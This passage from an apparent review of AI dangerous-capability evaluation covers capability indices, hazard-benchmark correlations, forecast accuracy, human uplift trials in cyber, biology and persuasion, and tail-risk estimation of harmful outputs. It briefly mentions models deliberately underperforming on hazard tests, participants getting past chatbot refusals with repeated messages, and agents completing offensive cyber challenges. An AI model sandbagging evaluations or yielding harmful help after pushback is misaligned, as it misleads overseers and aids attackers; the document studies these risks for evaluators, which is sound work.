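where $C_m$ is now the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of its curve. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An evaluator could place a hazard test on the same scale. If a cyber test had a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score about 5% on it and GPT-5 about 73%.

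*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that ability on this scale rose roughly linearly over time, although the calculation uses no dates or compute figures. This linear trend makes the index convenient for forecasting. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ and points out that the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so going from 130 to 140 need not be as much progress as going from 140 to 150. This is acceptable for forecasting, because the curve for each hazard test converts the index back into a success rate, but it matters more when reading a slowdown or an acceleration directly from the index.

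A forecaster also has to leave the hazard test out of the general score, since otherwise the test's results would be used to predict themselves. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues dropped a school mathematics benchmark from their table before predicting arithmetic.

### Which hazard scores follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety and hazard tests follow general ability. For the general score, they used the first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variation among the models. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that both measures rank the models in the same order, and −100% means that the orders are opposite. They scored every test so that a higher score means a safer model.

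| Test | A higher score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | less hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |
| Hazardous knowledge, cybersecurity | less hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | less hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| Sycophancy | less agreeing with the user for its own sake | −66.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | more attacks resisted | −31.4% |
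| TruthfulQA | fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | better recognition of moral norms | 82.2% |

The three hazard scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of knowledge that would be useful for weapons and cyber attacks. Models with stronger general abilities knew more of it. The scores correlated about as strongly with training compute, at −91.1% for biology, −85.7% for cybersecurity and −83.0% for chemistry. The paper is mainly concerned with the other end of the table, where a developer can improve a "safety" score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues warn that intuition is a poor guide to which tests behave this way, so researchers should measure the correlation for each one.

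If a hazard score mostly reflects general ability, evaluators can use ordinary benchmarks to decide which new models need expensive hazard tests first. They can also look for models that fall far from the fitted curve. A model that scores much lower than expected on a hazard test may lack the relevant training data, have been tested with a poor scaffold, or have deliberately underperformed. If a model scores much higher than expected, its developer may have trained it for that domain.

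These correlations are weaker evidence about the newest models than their high values suggest. Ren and colleagues compared models ranging from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and almost any test of knowledge would rank such different models in a similar order. Suppose the Pearson correlation between a hazard score and general ability is 0.86 across models of all sizes. If the general scores of the leading models vary only a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the fitted line, the correlation among them is about 0.39. The general score would then be a poor guide to which of the strongest models is the most dangerous, even though it separates weak models from strong ones well.

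A high correlation also leaves open the possibility that developers can reduce a hazard without weakening the whole model. It describes models as released, and most of their developers had not deliberately removed hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't show what would happen if one did. The results for knowledge also may not hold for action. Answering questions about cyber attacks is a different task from carrying one out, so the correlation for attacks on a live network has to be measured separately.

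### Forecasts for the start of 2026

To forecast the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, an evaluator needs to predict its general score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from public information. Each started from either training compute or release date and predicted the score directly, through the first principal component, or through the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

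The back-test covered 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. Each method was fitted to older models and then used to predict the scores of the best newer ones. The smallest typical error, 8.2 percentage points, came from using release date to predict the principal component, then using the component to predict the benchmark score. Replacing the component with the Elo rating gave an error of 9.5 points. Predicting scores directly from date or compute gave about 12, and using compute to predict Elo, then Elo to predict scores, gave almost 20. Release date probably did well because it also reflects better training methods. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the back-test was weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

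Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo for their actual forecasts because developers rarely disclose compute and few new models had results on every benchmark. They made a low-elicitation forecast from 17 models with a simple scaffold and a 2-million-token limit, and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best public results. The two could differ greatly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

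Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions from a survey of 421 people. RE-Bench, the third benchmark in the table, consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 equals the performance of human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
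|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The software forecast was 6 points too high, within the typical error of the back-test. The forecast for Cybench, the only hazard benchmark of the three, was 16 points too low, and the best system failed about half as often as expected. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on Cybench around December 2026, but GPT-5.5, which solved 91.5% of the challenges in the later study by Kassianik and colleagues, was available by May.

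Progress on RE-Bench was also much faster than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that level by the end of 2025, although the result covers only five of the seven tasks. The date falls inside the interval, but an interval of almost eight years is of little use to a developer planning safeguards.

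The low-elicitation forecasts are harder to check because no one is required to publish results from a simple scaffold. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists a Cybench score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. That score matches the forecast, but it may have been measured with a different scaffold from the one the forecast assumed.

The cyber forecast was too low, likely for two reasons. With the simple scaffold, no model had solved more than 20% of Cybench, so the data contained little of the steep part of the curve. Most of the models were also built before developers began training models to reason at length. Pimpale and colleagues correctly named this change as a reason to expect faster progress than they forecast. The survey participants also knew about the new models but still underestimated the Cybench result by 20 points. Epoch AI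 suggests that some of them failed to extrapolate the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cyber test.

### What a fixed amount of compute can buy

Better training can lower the compute needed for a given ability, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* measures this effect. For each level of training compute, it estimates the score that only 2% of models exceed. People have fine-tuned many of these models for their own purposes, so this score is a rough estimate of how well a large community can get the same base models to perform. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated score was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

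The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. On the mathematics benchmark, too many newer models exceeded it. Later tests of about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, gave similar results, with mathematics as the main exception.

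For safety purposes, calling the other four "stable" is generous. If the share is off by 2 points, twice as many models as expected could exceed the boundary, and an attacker will look for those models. The main comparison was also limited to neighbouring periods, most of them three months long, and to levels of compute that both periods covered.

The changes look larger when the study groups models by size. Between the earliest and latest models, the boundary for those with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the increase probably comes from longer training. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion, so a model of the same size can now be trained with nine times as much compute. The difference between the two benchmarks suggests that small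 models can learn to reason well but have trouble storing much knowledge.

Hazardous abilities may divide in the same way, though nobody has shown this. A test of facts about pathogens resembles MMLU-Pro, so the compute needed for a given score might fall slowly. Finding a flaw in a program is more like mathematics, so the compute needed might fall quickly, and a limit that once separated safe models from dangerous ones could be out of date within a year or two.

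Training compute may also be a poor predictor of specialised abilities. When the researchers reduced the scores to principal components, only the first clearly rose with training compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the lesser components generally rose too, but only within single model families. The two results are compatible if developers of different families use their compute to develop different strengths.

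### Where a general score misleads

Two models with the same general score can differ a lot in hazardous ability. In the data from Pimpale and colleagues, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had the same Elo rating, 1268. With the same scaffold, Claude solved 15% of Cybench and Llama solved 7.5%. GPT-4o and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were one Elo point apart, and solved 12.5% and 20% respectively. Each gap is only three tasks, because Cybench has few challenges. But Claude also led by 10 and 12 percentage points in the two pairs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems.

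Errors like these don't average out if they always favour the same developer. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* cites an Epoch analysis, "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", which found a second dimension in the differences between models. The paper therefore extends the index to four skills. More dimensions should improve predictions for models with unusual strengths, but an evaluator with data on only a dozen models can't estimate many dimensions reliably.

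Hazardous abilities are harder to predict from general ability when a model has had specialised training. Ruan and colleagues included families trained mainly on computer code, and these still followed a straight line against their own compute. The study's programming component could also represent this specialisation, because one of the eight benchmarks tested programming. If a developer trained a model mainly on exploits or protein design, and none of the standard benchmarks tested those skills, the general score would not reflect the added ability.

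Specialising in a related skill doesn't always make a model better at hacking. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, solved 5% of Cybench and none of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold. The general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 10% of Cybench and 12% of SWE-bench Verified. The difference in size may explain the gap, but specialisation in coding did not predict which model was better at hacking in this comparison.

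If a developer filters most virology texts out of the training data, the model may keep its general score but do badly on questions about pathogens. A curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate what it knows. The gap between the predicted and measured scores is a useful estimate of how much knowledge the filtering removed, as long as the evaluator can rule out a poor scaffold and deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples can help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

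The general score still matters for a filtered model, because a capable model can use documents that a user gives it. The low score on the pathogen test measures what the model can do without them. If a user supplies the missing papers, the higher prediction from the general score may be more accurate, so evaluators should test filtered models with and without such documents.

Smaller models can also match the hazard scores of larger ones by different means. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5% in November 2026 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.6%. The top nine models scored within six points of each other, although their average cost per test ranged from $0.05 to more than $5. Haiku used 19.5 million tokens per test, while GPT-6 Sol used 3.5 million and scored slightly higher. The one-point difference between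 Haiku and Opus may be chance, but the results show that general rank is a poor guide to cyber rank among recent models.

The general score can also predict the easy part of a task much better than the hard part. Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets from a known software flaw towards a working exploit. All the language models tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on a later stage. Before Opus 4.6, a curve fitted to the early stages would have looked reliable but given no information about when a model would reach the later stage. Evaluators need a separate curve for each stage. Until some model succeeds at a stage, they have to estimate its curve from partial progress or from tests with hints.

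## Measured effects on people: cyber, biology and persuasion

A model can exploit a software flaw by itself, but many of the harms that worry governments would require a person to act on a model's advice. That person may misunderstand good advice, follow bad advice, or have been able to do the task without the model. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it with randomized trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without the model.

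### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Let $P_1$ be the success rate of people with the model and $P_0$ the success rate of the comparison group. Researchers report uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

$$U = P_1 - P_0, \qquad R = \frac{P_1}{P_0}$$

In a 2025 laboratory trial, 68.8% of novices with access to AI models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of novices who had only the internet. The uplift was 13.5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.25. Without the comparison group, the 68.8% success rate would have looked like a large effect.

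The difference in success rates and their ratio can give very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 3% is an uplift of only 2 percentage points, but it triples the number of people who succeed. When 55% already succeed without help, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8, even if everyone succeeds with the model's help.

A model's own score can overstate or understate how much it helps people. A model that answers every question correctly gives no uplift on a task people can already do with a search engine, but a weaker model might give a lot if it gets beginners past the one obstacle that stops nearly all of them.

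To plot uplift as a curve, researchers need to measure outcomes at several doses, as medical researchers do to find a dose–response relation. The dose could be the training compute behind the model or the number of tokens each person may use. Researchers have to use the same outcome measure at every dose and assign people to doses at random, because people who choose to use a model heavily may differ from those who don't.

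Such a trial also needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing five models against one comparison group would take about 2,600 people, which is impractical for a task that takes weeks in a laboratory. Persuasion is much easier to study because a conversation takes about ten minutes and each participant's opinion is scored from 0 to 100.

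### Model size and single political messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) asked 25,982 American adults how much they agreed with a position on one of ten political issues. Some participants first read a message of about 150 to 250 words supporting the position, written by one of 24 language models or by a human researcher. The comparison group read no message.

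A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.87). Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters would therefore add only as much as going from 7 to 70 billion.

The largest models did worse than even the fitted line predicts. It predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. But GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion, were not significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. Adding a bend to the line didn't significantly improve the fit, so it's unclear whether the gains were levelling off or the estimates for single models were too imprecise to show them.

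Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect persuasiveness to level off as models grow. Small models often wrote incoherently, strayed from the topic or failed to argue for the assigned position. Once the researchers controlled for these failures, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The two frontier models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so a larger model could not become more persuasive by improving on either. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and none of the models had special training in persuasion.

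### Conversations: compute, training and prompts

A year later, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) moved from studying single messages to studying conversations. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote.

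The models ranged from roughly 7 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of estimated training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The cleanest evidence comes from the open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, which gained 1.83 points per tenfold increase (interval 1.42 to 2.25).

The relation was much less clear for models that companies had prepared for release. These models differ in their post-training, the training after the main run that shapes how a model answers. The estimated gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in size, differed by 3.50 points in a direct comparison. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably used several times as much compute.

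The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. This reward model then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In a separate comparison, they told models to use one of eight strategies, and giving facts and evidence worked best.

The table converts these gains into training compute with the formula for the compute-equivalent gain, using the overall slope of 1.59 points.

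| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | about 2 times |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 | about 28 times |
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama 3.1) | 2.32 | about 29 times |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | about 160 times |

The last column is very uncertain. The interval for the slope alone gives a range of about 40 to 1,900 times for the GPT-4o figure. If the true slope for companies' own models is close to zero, no amount of compute would match the effect of the newer post-training. Either way, training compute is a poor basis for a rule about persuasive models.

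A small model can also become as persuasive as a large one. When the reward model chose its replies, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9 and matched the older GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much training compute. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems. They could, but this small model relied on a version of GPT-4o as its reward model.

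More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to make up information increased its share of false claims but not its persuasiveness.

### Models against expert persuaders

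To measure what a persuader gains from a model, researchers also need to know how well people persuade without one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and models argue for the same ten British policy positions in text conversations. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political. The experts competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

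| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

We can read the models' lead as the uplift a person gains by having a model persuade for them. This uplift is largest for ordinary people and smallest for debaters. People and models working together might do better than either alone, but the experiments did not test this.

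Coaching helped the debaters only a little. They practised against the models and saw what a model would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and they still trailed the models by 4.1 points.

In one condition, the researchers held models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while models without these limits wrote 294 words in under a second.

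Slowing the models also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, persuasive effect rose with the number of claims, and the logarithm of that number accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, 25 fewer claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points. The slowed models' effect fell by only 4.2 points, which suggests that each further claim adds less when there are already many.

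This is good evidence that the rate of writing matters, because participants were randomly assigned to the slowed models. It is weaker evidence about the effect of claims in particular, because the slowed models also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell whether claims persuade individually or just make a case look strong.

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more real money than human canvassers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with the model or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

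Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked participants about the political issues again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. The study paid people to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign that wants a lasting change would probably have to keep people talking, which is harder outside a paid study.

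### Biology: a trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can measure a change of opinion in minutes, but a biology trial takes longer because participants have to learn laboratory work. The cell-growing result above comes from the largest such trial made public, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests.

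Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

Nearly everyone had expected more successes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial's researchers had planned for even higher rates. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.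 This floor effect in people makes the trial weak evidence that the models gave no uplift.

To learn more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI access, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of the interval is the more useful part, since it makes a threefold uplift on a typical task unlikely for these models and users.

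The two groups differed more clearly in partial progress than in complete success. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group completed the step. That group also succeeded about six days sooner in the cell-growing task. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

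### Written biology tests run ahead of practice

The same generation of models did far better on written questions. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models can also help novices when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without a biology background on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but they often did worse than the models alone.

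We can't compare this 4.16 directly with the 1.42 from the laboratory, because the tasks and starting rates were different. The written study was also small, with ten people taking the question-based tests and 47 doing the longer computer tasks. But the gap is large enough to suggest that novices, who already lose some of a model's ability when copying out its answers, lose much more of it at a laboratory bench.

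One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing and watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. Another is that the models gave wrong advice. On one of the harder tasks, they often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice is unlikely to notice. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

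If hands-on skill is the obstacle, better models will help slowly, but if wrong advice is the obstacle, they could help soon. RAND, an American research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, analysed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models.

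This makes the 2025 result a poor estimate of what a novice could do with a 2026 model. It doesn't provide a new estimate, because the accuracy of a model's advice doesn't measure how well a novice can use it, and nobody has reported a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models.

Participants' use of the models in the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose–response relation, but the evidence is weak. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The interval for the odds ratio also ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could still have a substantial benefit.

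### Cyber: from chatbots to agents

RAND's first cyber trial had a similar result to the one from the laboratory. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most estimates of uplift were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

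On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. A trial of this size can't measure such differences well, because comparing two groups of 40 gives a margin of error of about 22 points when around half of the people succeed. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the chatbots helped them more with starting than with finishing.

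The result also understates how much the models could help, because they still refused some requests. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more further messages to get past the refusal. Someone using an open model without refusals would not lose that time.

RAND published these findings on 28 May 2026, and a second RAND study largely superseded them four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and write software by itself. With Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, while participants in the first study had had eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when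 a process got stuck.

No novices took part in the second study, so it measured the model's own score, not uplift. The two may be close here. When almost nobody in the comparison group succeeds, $P_0$ is near zero and uplift is about equal to the success rate with the model. If the agent does nearly all the work, that rate depends mainly on whether the user can install and start it. Sperisen and colleagues reasonably expect that many people can, but they did not test this.

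They also saw one model use progress that another had left behind on a target system, so the times and costs may be somewhat too low for an attacker starting from scratch. Like most cyber tests, the challenges had no active defenders.

RAND's two results shouldn't be treated as a trend, because the second study not only used newer models but also replaced a chatbot with an agent and removed the human participants. Running Claude Opus 4.1 in the same agent software would show how much of the change came from the models. Such a quick reversal may not happen in biology, because an agent that can operate a computer still can't do a novice's laboratory work.

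### Getting from single trials to a curve

Human trials take so long that the models they measure are old by the time the results appear. The newest chatbots in RAND's first study dated from August 2025, more than nine months before its results came out. AISI's February estimate was that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold over that period. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the laboratory trial, proposes a separate series of randomized trials, ideally with a new trial every six months, to check whether benchmark results carry over to people. It names a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost, as the main barrier.

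Results from more frequent trials would still not be comparable if each trial used different tasks and participants. The laboratory trial could not separate the effects of different models even within its own data, because participants switched freely between them and two new models became available partway through. A later trial could assign some people to a 2025 model and others to a 2026 model, as long as the companies keep the older models available. If it measured step-by-step progress, it would need fewer people than a trial that counts only complete successes.

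Researchers could estimate the effects of models released between trials by asking each new model the participants' questions and scoring its advice. This costs little and could cover dozens of models. They could then use every few trials to measure how much a given improvement in advice raises people's success, and to check whether that relationship holds across model generations. They would have to measure it separately for experts, who can spot bad advice and already have the hands-on skills. GovAI recommends starting pilot studies of expert uplift now, since those trials will be substantially harder to design and run.

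## From measured ability to expected harm and decisions

Evaluations measure the success rate per attempt or the uplift for one group of people in a trial. The harm a model causes also depends on how many people use it, how often they try to misuse it and how much damage each success does. Developers and regulators need estimates of all of these, but evaluators have measured only some.

### How risk grows with the number of queries

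Evaluators test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but after release people may send it billions a day. Even a model that almost always refuses harmful requests will sometimes comply. If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a million queries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

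Real queries differ enormously in how dangerous they are, and the worst few carry much of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore forecast the tail of the distribution instead of the average. They define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Their method has four steps:

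1. Estimate $p$ for every query in the test.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$, which corresponds to the worst query among $n$.

If the line has slope $a$ (a negative number) and intercept $b$, the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries is

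$$\psi(n) = \frac{\ln n + b}{-a}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst has a $p$ of 1 in 10,000, and 1 query in 100 has a $p$ of at least 1 in a million. The two scores are −2.22 and −2.63, so the score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the line gives the last two rows of the table.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst one | Its chance of a harmful answer |
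|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If each of the 100,000 queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 12%. More than 90% of that risk comes from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries would contain about one of those. The average risk across the test queries would therefore usually be far too low.

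Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values from a distribution follow one of only three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, which appears as a straight line on these axes. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with scaling laws for loss, but they offer the analogy as motivation, not proof.

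### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues studied misuse through requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, used a small sample to forecast the worst query in a larger one, and compared the forecast with the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

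Across all the combinations tested, from 100 to 1,000 test queries and from 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been enormous. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Larger tests reduced the tail method's average error, which fell from 2.2 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000 for a deployment of 10,000 queries.

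Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that number. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's success rate would exceed 50%.

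The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate this by testing on past usage or running a small beta test, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on an untested extrapolation.

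Even a perfectly representative test can miss a whole type of failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a rare type that makes up a share $\epsilon$ of all queries. The chance that it is absent from $m$ test queries but appears among $N$ real ones is

$$P \approx e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right)$$

If a type of failure occurs in 1 query in 10,000, there is a 90% probability that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 queries but appear in a deployment of 100,000. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the failures that appeared in the test, and a close fit does not show that others are missing.

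### Measuring very small probabilities

Sampling whole answers is the most realistic way to estimate $p$, but it is expensive when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

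$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ sampled answers, the fraction is the original model's probability of producing that answer divided by the altered copy's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time and is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. Among 500 samples from the altered copy, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who took 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

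In the experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Ordinary sampling showed that one answer per query is not enough. The most likely answer from Llama 3.1 8B was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples, so a model that looks safer than another in a short test may be more dangerous in heavy use.

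Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording affected the chance of a harmful answer more than a few samples could have shown. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

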